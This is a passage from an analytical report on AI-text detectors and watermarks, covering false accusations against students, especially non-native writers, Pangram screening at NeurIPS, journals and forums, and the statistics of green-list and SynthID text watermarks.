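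Another international student told examiners that they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language. The university later described this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, although the transcript contained no such admission. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator found that the university had also failed to ask for notes and drafts, which its own procedures required, or to consider whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers. The Office left a separate finding of collusion in place because a tutor had given more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

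A university can treat a student's response to an accusation as a separate offence. In the Yale case, staff repeatedly asked Thierry Rignol for the Word file behind his exam answers, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026). At the hearing, months later, he explained that he had no Word file because he had used Apple Pages. He sent the Pages file within an hour but asked to wait a week before bringing in his laptop. That evening, before ruling on the exam itself, the committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming".

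A judge asked why a cooperative person wouldn't have mentioned Pages after the first few emails. The question is fair, but the committee could also have avoided months of confusion by asking for the original document in whatever program he had used. Punishing someone for concealment is reasonable if the university can show that he concealed something, but much less reasonable if he may have misunderstood a request.

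### What is at stake for international students

The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) was an early report on the problem. Taylor Hahn, who taught at Johns Hopkins University, saw Turnitin label more than 90% of a student's paper as AI-generated. When he asked the student about it, the student immediately produced drafts and highlighted sources, which convinced him that the software was wrong. Turnitin also flagged most of another paper, although Hahn had personally worked on its outline and drafts.

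Over the semester, Hahn noticed that Turnitin flagged international students much more often than other students. One teacher's impression can't establish a rate, and Turnitin later tested essays of at least 300 words and found no significant gap. But the two papers Hahn checked are good evidence that the software made serious mistakes on real coursework.

The same penalty can also have worse consequences for these students than for domestic students. American universities routinely warn them that suspension or expulsion could undermine their visa status. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, lost his international student status and his legal right to stay in the United States when he was expelled, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025).

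An accusation may continue to affect a student even after the university clears them. A student at the University of California, Davis, who was cleared in 2023, told reporters that the investigation remained on her record and that she would have to disclose it to law schools, according to Futurism. Students who sue may have to do so under their own names, which lets anyone who searches for them find the accusation. A judge refused to let Rignol sue anonymously, and Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports the same outcome for a student at the University of Michigan.

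### Proven, disputed and upheld

Courts mostly review the procedure, so the outcome of an appeal doesn't necessarily show whether the student wrote the work.

The panel that found against Yang did not rely on a detector, though his case is often grouped with false accusations by detectors. In August 2024 he took an eight-hour qualifying exam that prohibited AI tools. The graders thought his answers differed from his earlier writing and covered ideas from outside the course. They also found phrases that exactly matched ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. A five-member panel heard witnesses and unanimously concluded that he had more likely than not used AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that in February 2026 a state appeals court found substantial evidence for the panel's conclusion. Yang still denies using AI.

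The panel also trusted the graders to recognise AI writing, but the graders' judgement is weaker evidence because lecturers did poorly at this in the German thesis experiment. The matching phrases are more persuasive, though their strength as evidence depends on whether other candidates' answers matched ChatGPT's as closely, because a narrow exam question leads different people to similar answers.

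The evidence against Rignol also included more than GPTZero's result. A teaching assistant had picked out his exam from 72, partly because it was unusually long. One of his answers overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's, and he did relatively badly on the question where AI was least helpful. None of this is conclusive, and in August 2026 the lawsuit was still far from trial.

| Student | Outcome | Is the accusation known to be false? |
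|---|---|---|
| Hahn's student at Johns Hopkins | Teacher accepted the drafts | Almost certainly |
| Nursing student at ACU | University cleared her after six months | Very probably |
| Autistic student in England or Wales | University found no misconduct when it reconsidered | Very probably |
| Newby at Adelphi | Judge annulled the finding | Not decided |
| International student who looked up synonyms | Ombudsman recommended a fresh decision on AI use | Not decided |
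| Rignol at Yale | Lawsuit pending | Disputed |
| Yang at Minnesota | Appeals court upheld the expulsion | Disputed, with substantial evidence against him |
| Student who admitted undeclared AI use in a dissertation | Ombudsman upheld the zero | No |

These cases became public because somebody complained, sued or spoke to a reporter, so they can't show what share of accusations are false. ACU's records might have shown this for its own students, but the published figures conflict. Internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC listed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that AI accounted for roughly half of the confirmed breaches.

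These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. If half the confirmed breaches didn't involve AI, there could have been at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Adding the 1,500 dismissals leaves more than 3,000 referrals unexplained. Either the internal count was too high or many cases ended another way, for example with a finding of a different offence. ACU also said it immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone, while emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicated that staff regularly relied on it.

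### Vanderbilt's decision and what has changed

Vanderbilt University, in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), explained its decision by estimating how many papers the detector could have wrongly flagged. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so at the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin claimed, about 750 could have been wrongly flagged. The estimate assumes that people wrote every paper, which is reasonable because ChatGPT was not released until November of that year.

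Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had switched the feature on with less than a day's notice and wouldn't explain how it worked. The university cited the research on non-native writers, worried about students' privacy if staff turned to other companies' detectors, and expected detection to get harder as models improved.

That last expectation has proved wrong for the best products, at least on ordinary generated text. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag seven or eight of Vanderbilt's papers. But at the rate of just under 0.9% that Turnitin reported for its December 2023 model, it would still flag about 650. The concern about bias was a weaker reason to drop Turnitin in particular, because the Stanford researchers hadn't tested it. The objection about secrecy remains strong, since a percentage gives an accused student no reasoning to challenge.

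Turnitin told The Markup that only 2% of its institutional customers had chosen to hide its AI scores as of the end of July 2023. Many universities have since turned away from detectors. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) lists Waterloo, Curtin and two University of California campuses. Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's detector in February 2026, as its vice provost confirmed in the memo *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026).

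According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), the memo estimated that Turnitin had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of the nearly 150,000 assignments it checked in one term. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it assumes a 1% rate and treats all the assignments as human-written. The memo's more revealing figure is that a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, but the university already prohibited findings based on a detector alone, so staff should never have put them through hearings.

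### Why a gap in referral rates is ambiguous

A university may refer international students for misconduct more often than home students because its detector is biased or because more of them cheat. Critics and defenders of the detector may each treat the gap as proof of their own explanation. As an invented example, suppose two universities each check 10,000 essays by home students and 10,000 by international students, with detectors that catch 90% of generated essays.

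| | Home students at both universities | International students at University A | International students at University B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated essays | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Generated essays flagged | 450 | 900 | 450 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 48 | 45 | 494 |
| All flags | 498 | 945 | 944 |

Universities A and B both flag international students nearly twice as often as home students. At University A, the detector is equally accurate for both groups, and international students hand in more AI-generated essays. At University B, the groups cheat equally often, but the detector wrongly flags about ten times as many international students as home students.

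Real referrals are even harder to interpret, because students use AI for different purposes. Aformeziem cites research by Arslan and colleagues, which found that international students in the UK use AI mainly to overcome language barriers, understand unfamiliar academic conventions and meet writing standards. Some of this use may be polishing that their university allows. Lecturers may also check some students' work more closely than others'.

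Comparing how many of each group's referrals the university later dismisses would help a little. But a student who is afraid of losing her visa may accept a small penalty rather than risk a hearing, and the university would then count her as guilty. A test on essays that both groups wrote before ChatGPT was released would show how much of the gap comes from false positives.

### The case for keeping a detector

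Cheating harms honest students too. If a scholarship goes to the students with the five best essays in a class and three of those essays are AI-generated, three honest students lose it. One of them may be a non-native writer who wrote every sentence herself but whose English looks clumsy next to a model's. A Vietnamese student told The Markup he feared losing his merit scholarship if his work was falsely flagged as AI-generated. He could also lose it to classmates who cheat.

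Chopra (2026) reported in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that chatbots had made large-scale cheating easier than ever. In Britain, the share of undergraduates who said they put AI text straight into their assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026, according to a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank.

Some teachers want to use a detector only to decide which submissions to examine more closely. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that some staff at Washington State had found Turnitin's detector useful as a prompt to compare a submission with the student's earlier writing, particularly in online courses. They objected that the university had cancelled the detector largely because of uses that the university already prohibited.

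In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the University of Melbourne defends keeping the detector. It argues that critics often cite poor free tools and wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. However, students, tutors and student advocates there told Farrago that staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence.

Removing the detector also leaves teachers to rely on their own impressions, which may be less accurate. Australian Catholic University switched off Turnitin's detector in March 2025, and the university's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) referred staff to guides on features that might suggest AI writing. Bergin found that students there were still complaining about accusations months later. A lecturer who treats formal, slightly stiff English as a sign of AI could harm non-native writers more than a good detector would.

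### Safeguards

Melbourne requires staff to consider further evidence before they report a student, and ACU requires supporting evidence with every referral. In a casework note, the ombudsman for England and Wales advises universities to give the student all the evidence in advance, including the detector's report, and to weigh that report against other information. It also advises them to consider whether their assumptions about AI use could be biased against someone whose first language isn't English, and to explain why a lesser penalty wouldn't be enough.

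In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a post for HEPI, Anh Do (2026) argues that a detector score should never be sufficient evidence of misconduct and that universities should publish the false-positive rate they assume. Both recommendations are sensible, although Do runs MAAS EdTech, an education-technology firm, and may have a commercial interest in how universities respond.

Students in the United States have less consistent protection. According to *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths*, a page by the vendor GradPilot, the Department of Education warned in late 2024 that using a detector with a high error rate for non-native speakers could lead to a civil-rights investigation, but it rescinded that guidance in 2025. National-origin discrimination is still illegal, but the Newby ruling does not bind other courts.

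A rule that requires corroboration protects students only if the other evidence is independent of the AI detector's score. A lecturer who rereads an essay after seeing a score of 100% will probably notice whatever seems artificial in it. It would be better to have a colleague read the essay alongside several unflagged ones, without seeing the scores.

Universities need to investigate invented references too, even though these look like stronger corroboration of AI use. In one British case, a postgraduate said the false references in a flagged essay came from record-keeping mistakes, and supplied the real sources and earlier drafts. The university found misconduct without explaining why it found this evidence unpersuasive. After the Office of the Independent Adjudicator raised concerns, the university offered to look at the case again.

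Oral questioning can settle a case quickly. The student who had not declared using AI admitted it in a viva, and the Office of the Independent Adjudicator upheld the penalty because the university had clear rules and had considered draft notes and the student's explanations. But for a non-native writer, a viva also tests spoken English under pressure. She may understand her essay and still answer haltingly, especially if she finished it months ago. Examiners can allow for this by holding the viva soon after submission, letting her bring her notes, and judging her on how well she knows the argument rather than how fluently she explains it.

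## Screening by conferences, publishers and online platforms

A student accused of using AI usually gets a hearing, even if the university runs it badly. Someone who submits work to a conference, magazine or website has no general right to a hearing, and an editor can reject the work without giving a reason. The consequences of being flagged for AI use depend mostly on each institution's own rules.

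### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report an experiment. For 2026, the chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors could use AI freely in the research behind the paper. They had to state how they had used it and attest that they had followed the rule.

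The chairs then ran the roughly 970 submissions through Pangram 3.3.2, which flags a window of text if it estimates more than a 75% chance that the window contains AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. The chairs acted against 301 papers, nearly a third of the total:

| Share of windows flagged | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
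| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 50% or more | The author had declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence by 15 June |

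The first three rows make up the 178 outright rejections, 18.4% of all submissions. Under the second row, a researcher could have a paper rejected partly because a co-author's other paper was rejected. Submitting several papers as sole author is unusual but breaks no rule.

### Why the chairs used smaller windows

With Pangram's default windows of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the papers scored 90% or more. The chairs worried that Pangram might flag a whole window because of a small amount of AI text that their rule allowed. They switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share fell to 12.7%.

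Suppose a model wrote 100 consecutive words in every 300 words of a 3,000-word paper. If Pangram divides the paper into ten 300-word windows and flags them all, the paper scores 100%. If it used thirty 100-word windows instead, the same paper could score 33%.

Detectors are also less certain about shorter texts, so mixed passages explain only part of the drop. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, and all ten scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows they averaged 91%, and three fell below 90%. With 50-word windows the average was 62%. The chairs chose 100-word windows, accepting that some generated papers would escape automatic rejection in order to give more protection to authors who had used AI lightly.

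### How good the evidence was

As a control, the chairs tested 159 papers that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Pangram flagged at least half of the windows in 70.5% of the 2026 position papers, but in none of the FAccT papers. FAccT papers are often argumentative too, so the genre alone can't explain the NeurIPS scores.

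Finding no false positives in 159 papers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.9%, though the real rate is probably much lower. The comparison is also imperfect because the FAccT papers had already passed peer review, while the NeurIPS submissions included work by less practised writers. In addition, the published control used the default windows, whereas the chairs made their decisions with the shorter ones. The chairs had no older position papers to test because the track began in 2025.

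The control covers only people who wrote without AI, so the chairs ran a separate test to cover authors who had a model correct their English, as the rule allowed. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 process it in ten ways, from proofreading it to writing a new passage on the topic. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses and none of the permissible ones. When the model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged the result if the model had written 20% or less of it.

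Ten passages are too few to show that authors who followed the rule were safe from being wrongly flagged. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3% of copy-edited passages, about the rate that Saha and colleagues found for polished peer reviews, there would still be a 74% chance of no flags among ten. Even at a rate of 26%, that chance would be about 5%. The test does rule out a very high rate of wrong flags, at least for GPT-5.5 and these instructions. If Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited passages, as it did with research abstracts in one test, the chance of no flags among ten would be about 1 in 27,000.

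The passages came from published papers, whose English was already good. The chairs report that the permissible edits still changed the text substantially, but a rough draft in someone's second language could need far more correction. The chairs also used only one model, and Saha and colleagues found that Pangram's error rate on polished text depends heavily on which model did the polishing.

The test included translation, which the chairs class as borderline. They say that no permissible use led to a flag, but don't make clear whether that includes borderline uses. Someone who wrote her paper in Japanese and had a model translate it couldn't tell from this whether she was at risk.

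### Declarations and appeals

Under the third row of the decision table, a paper that Pangram scored at 60% was rejected without appeal if its author had declared no AI use, even truthfully, but stayed in the track if its author had admitted using AI. With the smaller windows, 62.3% of submissions, or about 600 papers, had at least half their windows flagged. The chairs acted against 301 papers, so around 300 others stayed in the track, presumably because their authors had declared some AI use and the papers scored below 80%.

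The chairs' reasoning is understandable, because a high score next to a denial suggests a false declaration, and lying is worse than careless editing. Given the FAccT control, their reasoning is probably right for most of these 22 papers. But authors who are wrongly flagged can honestly deny using AI, and those who did faced the lowest threshold and had no ordinary way to object.

The 123 authors who could respond had to supply an online version of the paper with its editing history and identify the text before the AI edits, just after the main AI edits, and in its final form. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked the result. An author who had used no AI would have no versions from before and after AI edits to identify, although the chairs said they might consider "well-motivated equivalents". The Japanese author could offer her original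 draft, but somebody would then have to compare it with the English.

Authors had little warning that they would need these records. The policy stated that breaking the rule could lead to rejection, but it did not mention a detector or version histories. In an earlier announcement, NeurIPS (2026) urged authors to read the rewritten call for papers carefully but did not mention the AI rule. The chairs expect such records to become normal in future years, which would at least let authors prepare.

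They also openly put the burden of proof on authors, because they think reviewers and the wider community shouldn't have to do the extra work of making finer distinctions. They announced the decisions before the June deadline, so the announcement can't show how many of the 123 appeals succeeded. If most authors produced convincing histories, the 80% threshold was too low, and some of the 79 papers in the second row probably deserved a hearing too.

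At ICML, a person checked every flag before the conference rejected papers over reviewers' AI use, and those reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use language models. The NeurIPS chairs combined Pangram's scores with declarations and submission patterns, but do not describe anyone reading the flagged papers before rejecting them.

I still expect that most of the 178 rejections were correct under the rule, because few papers that followed it are likely to have had four-fifths of their windows flagged.

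 The weak point is the treatment of the exceptions, who had no ordinary appeal.

### Journals and reference publishers

Journals have also started to screen submissions. *PNAS Nexus*, a general science journal, lists the AI-text detector Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). In the paper's test of 5,000 human-written abstracts, Pangram wrongly flagged one. The share of AI-rewritten abstracts that it labelled fully human depended strongly on the version of the model used and also varied between disciplines.

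If a journal restricts AI rewriting, the main unfairness may be that getting caught depends on which model version an author used. Two chemists could have their English rewritten in the same way, but if one used a version that Pangram recognises and the other used one that it often misses, only the first would have to explain herself.

*Announcing our partnership with Pangram Labs*, from the website World History Encyclopedia, describes a much stricter rule. The site accepts neither AI-generated nor AI-assisted writing, and it uses Pangram to assess submissions. A historian who writes an article in Turkish and has a model translate it would break this rule even if every fact and judgement were hers. A contributor whose article was flagged by mistake would lose the article, while the site would lose only one of many submissions.

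Other journals have rules that they don't enforce. Munger (2026) reports in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* that within two months he received three papers to review that he judged largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, and in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. The editors told him they would take no action, though he could raise his concern in a critical review. Munger relied on his own sense of how AI writing sounds, which is fallible. If he was right, the lack of enforcement burdened him as the reviewer and disadvantaged any author who had honestly disclosed AI use and risked a lower opinion of her work by doing so.

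### Labels and automatic rejection

Substack, the EA Forum and LessWrong use the same detector but act on its results differently. Substack scans a post when a reader requests it (Net Influencer, 2026). The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, labels posts automatically (EA Forum, 2026), while LessWrong rejects posts that the detector flags.

| Platform | What a flag leads to | How a writer can prepare or object | Who pays for a mistake |
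|---|---|---|---|
| Substack | A percentage for the reader who asked | Scan drafts first; flag or remove a wrong result | The writer, if a reader spreads the result |
| EA Forum | A public label: partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written | See the label on a saved draft; contact the moderators | The writer, through lost readers |
| LessWrong | Automatic rejection above a threshold | Message the moderators before or after posting | The writer, whose post doesn't appear |

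Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, argued that doubt about what is real also threatens writers "who use AI tools thoughtfully", according to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026). Such writers can explain their process in a "How I make this" statement. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* reports that Substack's AI detection scan covers posts, notes, replies and comments of more than 100 words.

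A hundred words is very little for a detector to work with. When deBoer split the 300-word section that Pangram had classified as entirely AI-written into smaller pieces, Pangram classified those pieces as human-written. Substack lets writers remove a result they think is wrong, but they can't remove screenshots of it. Substack's gentle design works well for readers who are privately curious, but less well when a reader wants to start a quarrel.

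Before introducing its labels in July 2026, the EA Forum asked authors to disclose AI use themselves. Some who had barely used AI added needless warnings, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The moderators now use broad bands, set so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. This should protect most people who only had a model fix their grammar, a use the forum specifically recommends to non-native writers.

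A non-native writer who lets a model redraft her whole post could get the same "Mostly AI-written" label as someone who supplied only a topic. One commenter wrote that he probably wouldn't read a post if a model had written half the words. Another objected that the label doesn't cover people who restate a model's bad research in their own words. Both comments are reasonable, because readers come to the forum partly for ideas and partly for contact with other people.

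### The LessWrong dispute

LessWrong allows light AI editing and lets authors use a model to find facts, arguments and examples. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised must go in a labelled block. One moderator placed the boundary somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. If an author "borrows language" from a model, the text no longer counts as human-written.

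In December 2026, an author objected after the forum's software rejected his post. He said he had written the prose himself but had used AI for research and for a translation, which he then paraphrased. The rules allowed the research. The translation is harder to judge, because a close paraphrase might keep enough of the model's wording to count as borrowed language.

The flag could have been a mistake, Pangram could have picked up traces of the translation, or the author could have used more AI than he said. Nobody has confirmed which of these happened, so the case isn't good evidence that the detector fails. It is better evidence that a single score can't settle how closely someone followed a source.

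Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, published a test of Pangram that month. Ruby, who helps run LessWrong, wanted to be fair to users who denied using AI. The test used 1,226 passages by 658 authors, all from before 2020 and chosen because they seemed likely to fool Pangram. Pangram flagged none of them as AI-generated or even AI-assisted. The old posts were public, so Pangram may have trained on some of them, but the result is still strong for a deliberately difficult sample.

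In samples from 2026, Pangram flagged 74% of new users' posts, up from 16% in 2024. For established users, the share rose from 3% to 6%. If Pangram wrongly flagged even 2% of the posts that newcomers wrote unaided, only about 5 of every 740 flags on newcomers would be false, so a moderator who doubts a newcomer's denial will usually be right. But passages written for the forum before 2020 can't show how Pangram treats someone who paraphrased a machine translation, and their writers may not resemble the people who join now.

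LessWrong's rules are also stricter for newcomers. An earlier policy page bars first-time writers from using any AI text output, and under the newer policy a newcomer's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists mainly of labelled blocks. When users discussed the policy, one complained about a blanket ban on substantial AI use, and another replied that labelled blocks are not a ban. The second user is right about established authors, but the difference is small for a newcomer who needs a model to write clear English.

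Established authors can also get a personal answer from the moderators. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher with several popular posts on the site, said that he dictates a draft, has a model rewrite it in his style and then edits the result. He worried that the policy would force him to label all of the text. The moderators checked four of his posts, found that their detector scored each at zero, and told him they were fine. This was sensible, because he stands behind every claim in the posts, but a newcomer who worked the same way would have broken the rule for first-time writers.

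### One detector behind many decisions

NeurIPS, *PNAS Nexus*, World History Encyclopedia and all three platforms use Pangram. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) lists three more users: a manuscript-scanning service, a content-moderation company and NewsGuard, which rates news outlets.

A rare mistake is more serious for the author it affects when publishers share a detector. If two publishers used unrelated detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, an author would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly flagged by both. If both use the same detector, an author wrongly flagged by the first publisher will almost certainly be flagged by the second for the same text. An editor may then take the second flag as confirmation. But a publisher that switched to a worse detector for the sake of variety would wrongly flag more people.

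### Lost commissions

Freelance writers have the least protection, because a client can hire someone else. Sally McGraw, the ghostwriter whose sample several detectors flagged, told the client that she had written it herself. According to NPR, she didn't press the matter because the job was minor. The client paid for the samples, but McGraw may have lost the larger commission to write the full book proposal. The client denies that the flags were the deciding factor, so it is uncertain whether they lost her any work.

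Ruberry (2026) reported in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* that people credited the detector with helping to end a lucrative book deal and exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. If those flags were right, the detector did what its supporters want. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warned in May that an author can lose a contract and a reputation because of a false positive. It also acknowledged that readers can lose trust in authors and publishers when AI books go undetected.

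Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, estimates that AI submissions have increased his workload by about 30%. He doesn't screen manuscripts with a detector, but thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. In his view, "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." That approach would have spared the Caine Prize winner a public dispute. But a writer who is rejected without explanation never learns that a detector was involved and can't correct the mistake. McGraw could protest only because her client told her.

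### Writers who change their style

McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words and sentence constructions. She also leaves out commas, hoping to make her prose inconsistent enough to pass as human. Alex Kirshner took the same kind of precaution by rewriting sentences, and the LessWrong commenter did so by using deliberate non-native quirks.

These changes may reassure a reader who looks for dashes, but they probably do little against a good detector. NPR describes a study in which Pangram still detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers after a person had rewritten the generated text. An honest writer also cannot know which features caused a flag, so she may give up habits that did not cause it.

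Draft scans on Substack and the EA Forum let writers see how their text scores before they publish. This is fairer than surprising them afterwards, but it gives anyone with a borderline score a reason to keep rewriting until it falls, and a spammer can do the same with generated text. Each round of rewriting takes a non-native writer longer and may introduce new mistakes.

All of this evidence comes from a few people describing their own habits. Researchers could compare authors' prose from before and after 2022 to see whether dashes and suspect words have become rarer, but they would have to distinguish writers who fear being flagged from those who have grown tired of the style.

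## Watermarks, labels and writing records as proof of origin

An honest writer whose style resembles a model's can do little to dispute a detector's result. A provenance check could help her because it relies on evidence of where the text came from rather than on its style.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. It contains no hidden characters, and readers can't see it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple version. With a secret key, it works like this:

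1. Before the model picks a token, a program combines the key with the preceding token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split is different after each preceding token.
3. The program slightly raises the model's scores for the green tokens. The model then picks green tokens more often where several words would do, but hardly ever changes its choice where only one makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack".
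4. To check a text later, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens.

If T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list and g is the number of green tokens in the text, the score is:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A person writing without the model uses about γT green tokens by chance, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a text's green-token count exceeds γT. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the checker counts 130 green tokens. The expected count is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unaided passages would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.003%. With that threshold, they detected 98.4% of 200-token watermarked passages from a small model.

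The best-known watermark in use is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It chooses tokens by a knockout tournament rather than a green list. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's predictions, scores each using the key and the preceding tokens, and pits them against each other, with the higher score winning each match. A checker with the key recalculates the scores and tests whether they are higher than chance would explain.

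### False positives on unaided writing

Learners' small vocabulary led early detectors to flag their English, but it doesn't make them more likely to choose green tokens, because the key sorts words at random. "Important" might be green after one word and red after another. A learner and a native speaker who each write 200 tokens unaided should both use about 100 green ones. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the evidence of detectors' bias against non-native writers therefore doesn't transfer directly to watermarks.

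This calculation treats every token as independent, so repetition can make it inaccurate. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested 100,000 Wikipedia texts in several languages with ten different keys and found far more false positives than the formula predicts. One ordinary article repeated the same few tokens so often that its score should have arisen by chance only once in 10^21 texts. The problem almost disappeared when they calculated exact probabilities and counted each repeated sequence only once. Without that correction, a learner who keeps using the same stock phrases could be at higher risk of a false positive.

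Some keys also flag more human writing than others, and a company may use the same key for everything. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a company with a bad key would wrongly flag 10% of human writing. They tested 1,000 keys on several kinds of text, with thresholds meant to give a rate of 1%. For the green-list watermark, up to 15% of the keys had a rate above 1.5%. A key that puts the usual continuations of "the" on the green list, for example, raises nearly everyone's score. A key could similarly favour the stock phrases of exam essays, so learners might be wrongly flagged more often than native speakers under one company's watermark and less often under another's.

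A much stricter threshold solved this. When Dao and colleagues cut the target from 1% to 0.0025%, no key exceeded 1.5%, and the checker still caught nearly as many long texts for most watermarks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of 4 is almost as strict.

That remedy doesn't work for one version of the SynthID-Text checker. This version has no formula for its false-positive rate and needs a sample of human writing to set the threshold. When Dao and colleagues set the threshold with web pages, the checker worked well on similar pages but wrongly flagged over a third of unwatermarked Python code. They suspect companies use this version but can't confirm it. Essays differ less from web pages than code does, but a university should still test the checker on its non-native students' unaided work before relying on it.

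### Polished and translated text

A watermark applies to the words a model chooses, whoever supplied the ideas. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, about 80% of the model's tokens were green. Suppose a model polishes a draft, and 80% of the words it chooses are green, compared with 50% of those it leaves alone:

| Text | Share of words the model chose | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200-token passage, fully generated | 100% | 8.5 |
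| 200-token passage, heavily polished | 50% | 4.2 |
| 200-token passage, lightly polished | 10% | 0.8 |
| 5,000-token paper, lightly polished | 10% | 4.2 |

The lightly polished paper gets the same score as the heavily polished passage because it is 25 times as long. A high z means a model almost certainly helped write the text, but not that it wrote much of it. An editor could learn more from the share of green tokens, which is 65% in the passage and 53% in the paper. But the share wouldn't distinguish a translation from a generated text, since a model chose all the words in both.

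Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) acknowledges that the company's watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, but a few grammar and punctuation corrections may not be enough to register. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who draft a release themselves and use Claude only to clean it up or translate it. Their release could still carry an AI mark.

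A person's own English barely affects the watermark score, but the watermark can still burden non-native writers more when they use permitted AI help. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) describes research by Yangxinyu Xie in which essays by non-native speakers carried stronger watermarks than essays by native speakers under identical rules on AI assistance, because the model had changed more of their text. If the model chose 10% of the words in a native speaker's 1,000-token essay and 25% of those in a non-native classmate's essay of the same length, their scores would be about 1.9 and 4.7. Only the classmate would exceed the threshold, though both had followed the same rule. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie calls such patterns "digital accents".

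*Who Gets Flagged?* counts these results as false positives because the help was allowed. Strictly speaking, the checker is correct, since a model did choose the words, and the mistake is to treat the result as misconduct. One proposed remedy is to use sample essays to set a separate threshold for each group. This would again require a university to sort students by first language, and Dao and colleagues' results suggest that a threshold set on one kind of essay may fail on another.

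### OpenAI's objection and what has happened since

An August 2024 update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* said that the company had developed a text watermark but had not released it and was still considering alternatives. Its research suggested that watermarking could affect some groups disproportionately, and might "stigmatize use of AI as a useful writing tool" for non-native English speakers. The company also said that people could remove the watermark by rewriting the text, and that even a low false-positive rate would produce many errors over a large volume of text.

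Two years later, European law required AI companies to mark generated text, and OpenAI announced its approach on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that developers using OpenAI's API could turn the watermark on, and that text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU would carry it within weeks. OpenAI's checker detects the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access to the checker first.

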